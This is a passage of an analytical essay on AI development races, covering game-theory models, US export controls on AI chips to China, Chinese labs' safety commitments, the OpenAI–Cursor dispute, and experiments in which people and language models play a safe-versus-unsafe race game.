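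### What rivals can see

To show why hidden progress makes pacing harder, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model becomes visible to rivals, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a lag L. A firm that stops pacing can then race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). Its rival starts racing once it finds out but can't close the gap.

In the example with h = 0.25, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is at most about 0.89 units of time, which would give the cheat a lead of about 0.36. Below h = 0.2, joint pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag, while at 0.4 or above it is an equilibrium at every lag. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten the lag.

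Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that knowledge of rivals increases the danger. In their model, teams can use this knowledge only to decide how many precautions to skip. When firms can respond to one another over time, they can use it to punish a rival that cheats. Companies that release several models a year are probably closer to this second situation.

Even so, transparency has a drawback. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh find that quicker detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. Each firm would like its rival to stop first, and with faster news it loses less by waiting for confirmation. They also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, it can keep the race going by itself, and every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are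 sensible and have equal technology.

### A frontrunner and a laggard

In the unreviewed preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether self-interest could lead two rival states to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm a catastrophe does to each state.

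Suppose W is 1, so the loser gets nothing, and the measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1. If the gap in capability is 0.2 and both states pause, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning. Racing while the frontrunner pauses raises that to 38 per cent. If the frontrunner races while the laggard pauses, its chance rises only from 88 to 97 per cent. The laggard therefore gains much more from racing, even though the two states have the same values and face the same catastrophe.

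The table shows how large C must be before each state does better to pause.

| Capability gap | Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | Frontrunner, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.35 | 3.56 |

If C is 3 and the gap is 0.1, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and otherwise both will race. If the gap is 0.2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Once C rises above 3.56, the laggard also prefers to pause, so a moratorium is stable without enforcement, which is the paper's main point. Roussel and colleagues think that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as very damaging, though they accept that competition still dominates.

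It is less clear that companies would reach the same point. A C of 3 means a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. In both company models above, a disaster leaves a firm with nothing, which corresponds to a C of 0. At that value, this laggard would never join. Managers may care about more than profit, though.

Racing here also differs from racing in Fudenberg and Koh because it always means accepting more danger, so a laggard can't catch up safely and then stop. A pause doesn't end the contest, because one of the states still wins afterwards, usually the frontrunner. The laggard would probably lose under a moratorium, so it would turn one down even if it thought the terms were perfectly fair.

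### Chips, rules and suppliers

One objection is that these models exclude grievances by assumption, so they can't show whether grievances matter. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms have the same top speed and the same profit function, no government restricts them, and no supplier can refuse to sell to them.

One reply is to model the grievances as changes in speed or profit. Exclusion from compute, for example, lowers a firm's top speed. Suppose two firms are level on the safety line with h = 0.25, and a chip shortage limits one of them to a speed of 0.8. Fudenberg and Koh don't consider this case, but we can work it out from their profit function. The unrestricted firm would defect, because its rival can no longer keep up. It gets 4 if it breaks away and both then race, compared with 3.33 from pacing. The restricted firm would keep to the agreement despite its grievance, because it would get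 only 1.82 from breaking away before the other soon overtook it. The hazard needed to sustain joint pacing rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

Unequal rules can be modelled in a similar way. A licence that makes it harder for an entrant to sell stronger models lowers the entrant's a. If a falls from 1 to 0.8, the entrant prefers joint pacing to joint racing at any hazard above 0.12, so the unfair rule makes it more willing to slow down. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams that ignore safety may be found out and lose market access. They then earn nothing because nobody adopts their products, which gives teams a reason to be careful.

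Outside suppliers are harder to model. Gan cites work by Jensen and colleagues on compute prices and safety subsidies, so economists can include the cost of chips. But a model with a fixed price or a fixed top speed leaves out the supplier's own decisions. A chip maker has its own reasons to want more customers, and it might help an entrant precisely because the leaders are holding back.

The reply also works only for decisions about speed and safety. A firm in these models can't lobby, go to court or decline to sign a code. The models can explain why a developer with no complaint would race harder, but not why Mistral signed the EU's code and Meta didn't.

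## The view that withholding chips contains a dissatisfied developer

A government worried about a dissatisfied developer can offer it a larger share or keep it too weak to act on its dissatisfaction. Power transition theory gives some support to the harsher policy, since a weak state tolerates an order it hates. A developer without chips may likewise think the rules are unjust, but it can't train a model strong enough to change them. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers are the main test of whether this policy works.

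In the earlier example of Powell's inequality, the dissatisfied state expected 0.5 from war and had 0.33 from peace. If an outsider cut its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4, war would be worth only 0.3, and the state would accept the status quo but value it no more than before. But chips are also part of what a developer gets from the status quo. If the same measure also cut the state's share from 0.33 to 0.2, the state would prefer war again, even though it was weaker. Denial works only if the loss of power exceeds the loss of share by at least the original gap between the values of war and peace, which was about 0.17 here.

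### The case for denial

Dario Amodei has argued for withholding chips from China since at least January 2025. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes an essay in which he wrote that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the US would have powerful AI, and China might then pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, he wrote, the world would be "unipolar", at least temporarily.

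He has also linked the American lead to safety. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he said that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back. He said developers with a two-year lead could spend six months of it making their systems safe. If the two sides were evenly matched, each would have to worry both that the other's systems were unsafe and that the other would dominate it.

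According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the US could achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acts against chip smuggling, offshore rental and the copying of American models. The paper cites an estimate that with stronger restrictions the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

A rough calculation connects the two figures. If capability depends only on training compute, and the leaders use four times as much each year, a country with an eleventh of their compute would be log 11/log 4 years behind, or about 21 months. If the leaders used ten times as much each year, it would be about a year behind. Because the relation is logarithmic, halving that country's chips would add only six months to the gap in the first case and less than four in the second.

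In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. He backed two bills, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, and by November he was also asking for a third, the Chip Security Act, according to the newsletter thezvi.

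Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that senators planned to include all three in the annual defence bill. Together the bills would restrict advanced chips from reaching foreign competitors, require security mechanisms that detect smuggling, and make it harder for China to buy chipmaking equipment through other countries. They have opponents in Washington. Lawfare, a national security law publication, notes that the White House's AI czar criticised OVERWATCH, which would put chip exports under oversight like that for arms sales.

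Anthropic competes with the developers it wants to deprive of chips. It also accuses them of distillation, meaning training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company used this accusation to press for tighter controls. Anthropic has restricted its own sales too. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company in the Senate, said that it had stopped serving firms whose majority owners are in restricted regions such as China, wherever the firms themselves are based. That presumably cost it some revenue, though it also kept its models away from competitors. Amodei could be right, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell AI models.

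His claim about safety also depends on what the leaders do with their lead. Anthropic, for example, postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The models in the previous section differ on whether a bigger lead would make other leaders more careful, and in the example with a chip shortage, the unrestricted firm broke the agreement. Withholding chips might therefore restrain the weaker developer but make the stronger one more likely to break an agreement. Amodei's proposals partly address this, because he also wants American law to require testing and to allow the government to block training when safeguards fall behind.

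### The case against denial

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that withholding American chips undermines itself by speeding up the search for Chinese ones. Most Chinese models still run on Nvidia chips, but developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu are adapting new models to domestic hardware and have trained some models on it. As they depend less on American suppliers, the US has less to bargain with. Graylin isn't a neutral observer, since he spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

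Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and still can't make enough good ones. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. These figures measure whether China is catching up, so they don't contradict Graylin's argument, which is about whether China could eventually do without American chips. Huawei's output could still grow over that year if Nvidia's more than doubled.

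There is a similar disagreement about efficiency. Graylin says the controls prompted DeepSeek's efficiency breakthroughs. Anthropic says that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but can't replace it, and that developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Both could be right if a shortage of compute pushes engineers to use it more efficiently but also limits how many experiments they can run.

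Graylin's other main argument is about trust. He compares commercial competition in AI to a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or hares separately. The stag feeds each hunter for a month, and a hare feeds one for a week. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. If a month is four weeks, a hunter should go for the stag when the chance that the other will come is above one in four. Neither hunter gains by betraying the other, so the main obstacle is suspicion. Chip denial could do a lot of damage if it pushed each side's trust below the level needed for cooperation. Graylin accepts that military competition is closer to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side is tempted to take advantage of the other's restraint.

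He also claims that every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a lost chance to discuss safety. Anthropic instead expects China to engage most productively when the US is far ahead. So far the controls haven't prevented official contact. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed steps the White House took, while the controls were in force, to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China.

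But neither country gives up much by setting up a hotline. They would give up far more by limiting training, and it is unclear what China would get in return. In the same essay, Amodei wants the US to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which seems to rule out offering chips in exchange for cooperation. The US could still offer something else, such as limits on its own developers.

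Withholding chips, as Amodei proposes, also gives an individual Chinese developer little reason to behave well. As with the cartel conditions, the threat of losing chips can't deter a developer that won't get them whatever it signs. Amodei's coalition does offer membership to countries that meet its standards, but one of those standards is to reject AI-powered repression, which a Chinese company can't do on its government's behalf.

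### What the American rules cover

Until November 2026 the US controlled the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies much more tightly than their use. A Chinese developer could rent time on controlled chips in a data centre outside China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Financial Times, as cited by Anthropic, found Alibaba and ByteDance training their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. A developer could use this gap without breaking the rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, had itself advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations.

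The bureau changed that with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Under its main provision, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This unit measures computing speed, added up across all the chips involved. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands, so the limit is low for a developer that wants to train one.

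The rule also covers chips already in place, so data centres that serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require licences too, with an exception for companies based in the US, because American officials think chips sent to those countries are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved buyers.

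Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that officials will review applications for data centres case by case. Officials could therefore, in principle, reward a developer for its safety record. But the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it applies to a Chinese developer however careful it is.

The rule may also be fragile. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had previously asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

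### What reached China

Chinese developers have fewer chips than they want, and both Washington and Beijing are responsible. After the US allowed sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying it. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that none had been sold when Graylin wrote. Lawfare describes China as both approving and limiting imports. A Chinese developer that can't get H200s may therefore have a grievance against its own government.

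Other chips reached China illegally. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reports by officials and journalists that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that news of smuggling and loopholes suggested that vast quantities of advanced American AI technology had reached China. There is no reliable public count, and a total based on court cases would omit smuggling that was never prosecuted.

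Chinese executives' statements suggest that the chip shortage still hurts. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. Anthropic cites more recent complaints from leading Chinese labs, including one from an executive at a large cloud company who called the impact of American chip supplies "huge, really huge". The executive also dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

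Anthropic selected these remarks, and an executive who wants more chips has good reason to stress the shortage. The remarks still count against the claim that the controls don't matter, and Liang's complaint came before most of the conduct it might explain.

The Hindustan Times opinion column *The Jensen Huang Panic* defends the old arrangement on different grounds. It argues that offshore access was a deliberate trade-off that drew Chinese customers away from China's own chip factories and let the US watch what those customers were doing. If so, the November rule will hold Chinese developers back more in the short run but give Chinese suppliers more business. It is hard to predict how quickly those suppliers could use the extra business to improve their chips.

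### Why a gap in months can't settle the question

Both sides cite the gap between American and Chinese models. Graylin puts it at two or three months, down from 12 to 14, even though the US tightened its controls over the same period. Anthropic says it is at least several months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six or seven months.

An analyst measures such a gap by taking the best Chinese model and finding when an American model first performed as well. The result depends on which tests the analyst uses and which models the analyst can see. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so a comparison of publicly available models would have made the American lead look smaller than it was. Graylin also points out that four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, were Chinese. But the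 Chinese models he describes cost about a tenth as much as American ones, and customers may prefer a cheap model to a better one.

A shorter time gap also doesn't always mean that the follower is closer in capability. Suppose the follower is 10 points behind on some index and the leader gains 15 points a year, so the gap is eight months. If the leader then doubles its pace and the follower matches it, the follower is still 10 points behind, but the gap is now four months. Faster progress at the frontier could therefore explain part of the reported narrowing.

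Chips are one of several things that affect how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones closely, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream. Drafting includes distillation, reading published research, and using methods that American developers have already shown to work. It seems to shorten the gap by about seven months, which can hide the effects of a chip shortage.

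The following cases use invented numbers that fit ChinaTalk's estimates.

| Invented case | Months behind with neither controls nor drafting | Added by chip controls | Removed by drafting | Observed gap | Gap if the US lifted the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls work | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Controls do nothing | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An observer would see a seven-month gap in both cases. A supporter of the controls could say that China would otherwise be much closer, while a critic could say that the controls had achieved nothing. Anthropic's account is especially hard to test by the size of the gap. Anthropic calls the controls incredibly successful and attributes the small gap partly to smuggling, offshore rental and distillation, so it could take a large gap as support for its account and a small one as evidence that the loopholes need closing.

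A change in the rules offers a better test, because observers can compare the same developers before and after it. The *Jensen Huang Panic* column mentions a Reuters report that new controls on chips and distillation had visibly slowed Chinese progress within weeks. That would be too soon for the rule on offshore rental to be the cause, since existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get licences. Even then, the effects of chip and distillation controls will be hard to separate if both tighten together. Comparing Chinese developers that relied heavily on offshore rental with those that didn't would be more informative.

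### Whether chip-denied developers join safety agreements

A developer may sign or refuse a safety agreement whether it lags far behind or keeps up. For predicting what a dissatisfied developer would do, its record on safety commitments therefore matters more than how far behind it is.

Chinese developers have been more willing to join safety commitments than the critics' argument suggests. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Signatories promised to assess severe risks from their models and publish their plans for managing them. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a Chinese industry alliance's commitments, which included testing their models for safety. Both signings came after the American controls began, and DeepSeek, like Mistral, joined despite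 a documented grievance, signing five months after Liang's complaint.

These signatures show only that denying a developer chips doesn't make it refuse every commitment. Both sets of commitments were voluntary and left companies free to train models as large as their chips allowed. DeepSeek may also have signed for reasons unrelated to its view of the US, since few Chinese companies would want to be missing from a prominent domestic list. A limit on training would be a far better test, because a developer that signed it would give up some of its chance to catch up.

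The record after signing is weaker. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, on a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, also refused weapons-related requests far less often than American frontier models did.

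Poor results and little publication suggest weak compliance with the spirit of the commitments, but they don't prove that a company broke them. A lab can test a model without publishing the results, and Graylin says the Chinese government reviews models before public release. He describes China's AI industry as one of the most heavily regulated in the world, though a government review may look for quite different things from a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

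It is also doubtful that chip denial caused the weak record. A shortage could lead a developer to use its scarce compute for capability and do less testing. But these companies are also behind the frontier and work under a different legal system, and many publish their models' weights. All 13 labs are subject to the controls, so comparing them with each other can't separate these explanations. Comparing them with developers such as Mistral, which also trails the leaders and publishes weights but can buy American chips, would help. If Mistral's testing were much better, the case against chip denial would be stronger.

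Chinese developers have more clearly worked around the rules that exclude them. They rented chips abroad while the law allowed it, and American officials and companies say some also used smuggled chips and copied American models through fraudulent accounts. This behaviour is revisionist in the sense used here, but it challenges the distribution of compute, and a developer could do all of it while keeping its safety commitments. Even the copying is weak evidence that being denied chips caused this behaviour. Graylin says that most or all labs distil one another's models, and one developer with plenty of chips has admitted to it.

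### When a rival cuts off the supply

That developer was xAI. Its parent company, SpaceX, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that one of OpenAI's examples was Musk's admission in court that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI also refused to provide future models during the notice period.

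OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor itself of breaking a contract, although it presented the cutoff as a response to past conduct, which makes the cutoff look like the kind of penalty that export controls lack. Cursor lost access because of who had bought it, much as an overseas subsidiary can lose access to chips because its parent is Chinese. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, complained that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure.

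The cutoff could do little to contain anyone. Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, and Musk said he couldn't care less. Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* predicted that Cursor would rely more on xAI's models and SpaceX's data centres. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that users could still reach OpenAI's models through their own accounts or through Microsoft and Amazon.

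These were all predictions and promises from before the shutoff date, and Cursor had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers. Still, several companies sell good coding models, and Anthropic gained business by supplying a customer that OpenAI had dropped. A Chinese developer that loses access to Nvidia's chips has far fewer alternatives, and the US government can stop other American companies from supplying it.

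The dispute also can't explain xAI's earlier treatment of safety agreements. xAI declined to sign two chapters of the EU's code of practice in 2025, a year before OpenAI's announcement, when it had no grievance about Cursor.

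## Whether people who fall behind choose unsafe development

A developer that can't get enough chips is usually also behind its rivals, so observers can rarely tell whether its grievance over chips or its position in the race affects its behavior more. Researchers can vary the two separately in an experiment. So far they have studied the effect of position, using a simple game in which players act as companies racing to develop a technology.

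In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them at random. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who went further won 100 points, worth £2, which the players split if they tied.

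Each round also paid a few points:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earned more whatever the rival did, but it created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a cap of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40 per cent risk. Losers kept their few points and faced no risk. A setback did not harm the rival, whereas a disaster in the theoretical race models hurts everyone.

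### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the cap was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected Unsafe play to depend on each person's attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand by offering a choice of six gambles.

The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time under the 60 per cent cap and 56.4 per cent under the 90 per cent cap. Players' attitudes to risk didn't significantly predict their choices.

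The group with a 10 per cent cap, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time. This was significantly more often than either of the other groups in a direct comparison, so people may have paid some attention to risk. But South Africans made up 67 of the 97 people in this group and 24 of the 105 in the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics.

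### Reacting to the rival and to the score

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they hadn't registered in advance, and such patterns are more likely to be flukes. The regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 people to estimate how the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) varied with what had happened so far.

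The clearest pattern was that people tended to copy their rival's previous move. The coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round was 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were therefore 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. If such a player had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, the chance would be 65 per cent after an Unsafe one.

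The evidence on position is much weaker. In a regression that controls for the player's first-round choice, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048). By that estimate, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it 43 per cent of the time when one step ahead and 57 per cent when one step behind. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113), which isn't significant at the 5 per cent level.

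Those figures also apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. Adding up the coefficients from the first version gives a different answer for other situations:

| Previous round | Coefficient per step ahead | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead, if 50% when level |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | +0.170 | 54% |
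| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

After playing Unsafe, players were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again when they were ahead. In a simpler version of the model that doesn't separate these situations, being ahead has a small positive coefficient (0.065) that isn't significant. In the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the rival's move (p = 0.057) and position (p = 0.064) both narrowly miss significance. "Drives" in the title is therefore too strong, and the researchers themselves warn against reading the coefficients as causes.

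### Why winners played Unsafe more often

Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points according to a later analysis of the same data. This follows from the scoring, so it isn't evidence against the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. A player's distance is the number of rounds plus half the number of Unsafe moves, so whoever chooses Unsafe more often always wins. In a nine-round race, for example, someone who chooses Unsafe six times travels 12 steps and beats someone who chooses it four times and travels 11.

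For the same reason, the player in the lead is the one who has chosen Unsafe more often so far. Leaders are therefore more likely to be people who prefer Unsafe, which can hide any tendency to choose it less often when ahead. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of this difference between people, which may be why the effect of being ahead or behind is clearer in that analysis.

A trailing player has an obvious reason to choose Unsafe, since the rival always moves at least one step and a Safe move can never close the gap. But catching up isn't always worthwhile. Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled four simple strategies, and with the 90 per cent cap the only stable one was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. A player who does this against someone who always chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind for good, with no prize but also no risk of a setback.

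### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models each play the same game against a copy of itself in August. They compared 60 records of play from each model with those of 340 people. They also trained a statistical model on each group to predict its next choice, and measured how much the prediction relied on each of five facts, including the rival's last move and the gap between the players.

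| Players | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Predictive weight of rival's last move | Predictive weight of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move predicted its choices poorly. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the risk cap was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival was a copy of itself that did the same, so its apparent reaction to the rival's last move was due to the cap.

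People also differed from one another far more than copies of a model did. A sorting algorithm found eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the people, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into just three.

Pham and colleagues then ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Adding companies did not consistently raise or lower the share of Unsafe choices. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 83 and 87 per cent of the time.

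Rank seemed to matter for GPT-5-nano, which chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when last. However, a company can be last only if a rival has already chosen Unsafe, so the model may partly have been reacting to its rivals. When the researchers told the model that its chief executive enjoyed risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues attribute this reversal to the scoring, because a model that often chooses Unsafe takes the lead by doing so.

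It is also unclear whether the models could follow the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

### What the race experiments leave out

Neither experiment gave players the kind of grievance a developer might have. All players started level, with the same options and under the same rules, and players fell behind because they chose Unsafe less often than their rivals. A new entrant in AI, by contrast, starts behind, often for reasons outside its control.

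The players also had no agreement to refuse or break, so the experiments measure only something like racing harder. The players were either individuals playing for a few pounds or language models, whereas a company has investors, lawyers and a board.

The tendency to follow a rival's Unsafe move with another could still involve resentment. An Unsafe move takes 0.4 points from the other player in that round, and that player can take 0.4 points back by choosing Unsafe in the next. But responding with Unsafe is also a sensible way to avoid falling behind. Both motives lead to the same choice in this game, so the results don't show whether resentment played a part.

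### Paying to reject an unfair offer

The ultimatum game gives economists better evidence on resentment. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the proposal or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but many people turn down small shares.

*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reject unfair offers out of anger or to change the result. Proposers could offer an equal split or keep 80 per cent. In half the games a rejection left both players with nothing, and in the other half the proposer kept the money anyway. Proposers didn't know which kind of game they were in, so their offers couldn't depend on it.

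Responders rejected 33.3 per cent of the unfair offers when rejecting cost the proposer money, but only 6.5 per cent when it didn't, even though they reported being angrier in the second case. In the first case, a responder who rejected an offer gave up 20 per cent of the money to take 80 per cent away from the proposer.

These results give some idea of how much people value acting on resentment, which can't be worked out from the cartel conditions. They also suggest that a resentful developer would refuse an agreement mainly when refusing hurts the developer it resents. An entrant that stays out of a pacing agreement may force the leader to give up either the agreement or its lead. Refusing to sign the EU's code of practice does little harm to any rival, so Meta's refusal looks more like the game in which the proposer keeps the money after a refusal.

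How unfair an offer seems depends on its size, what else the proposer could have offered, and what the recipient expected. *Fairness overrides reputation* found that people were most likely to reject an 8–2 split when the proposer could have chosen 5–5. In *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making*, people rejected unfair offers more often when they came from a group they had expected to be fair. A licence condition may therefore cause more resentment if the regulator had an obvious fairer alternative or had promised equal treatment.

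There are good reasons to expect firms to be less willing to reject a deal just to punish a rival. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues note in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) that earlier studies found little change in behaviour as the sums grew. Their own experiment used much larger sums, and rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose. An agreement among frontier developers could involve billions of dollars, and few investors would let a chief executive give that up to punish a rival. A founder with firm control of a company is freer to act on resentment, partly at other people's expense.

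A firm may also reject a bad offer to get a better one later. Buskens and colleagues ruled out this motive by matching people anonymously and not telling proposers about rejections until the end. AI developers deal with the same regulators and rivals for years, so a refusal on its own is even weaker evidence of resentment than a rejection in the laboratory. None of these bargaining experiments tested firms.

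### Separating grievance from rank

To separate the two explanations, an experiment could give followers the same disadvantage and vary only where it came from. Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, did something similar with bargaining, and found that people accepted small offers more readily from a random device than from a person. The AI race game could use four groups:

| Group | Follower's starting position | Source of the disadvantage |
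|---|---|---|
| Level start | Level | None |
| Chance | One step behind | A coin toss |
| Leader's rule | One step behind | The leader, who could have chosen a level start |
| Outsider's rule | One step behind | A third person with nothing to gain |

Comparing the chance group with the level group would show the effect of rank, and comparing the leader's-rule group with the chance group would show the effect of grievance. If followers chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time from a level start and 60 per cent in both the chance and leader's-rule groups, rank alone would explain the increase. If the figure were instead 70 per cent in the leader's-rule group, grievance would explain the extra 10 points. The outsider's rule is the condition closest to government regulation.

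A leader who imposes an unfair rule may also seem likely to play Unsafe, so a follower might play Unsafe out of caution. To prevent this, a computer could toss a coin to choose the leader's move in each round, while the leader still receives the earnings. Followers would know this, so they would expect the same play from every leader but could still hurt one who had treated them unfairly.

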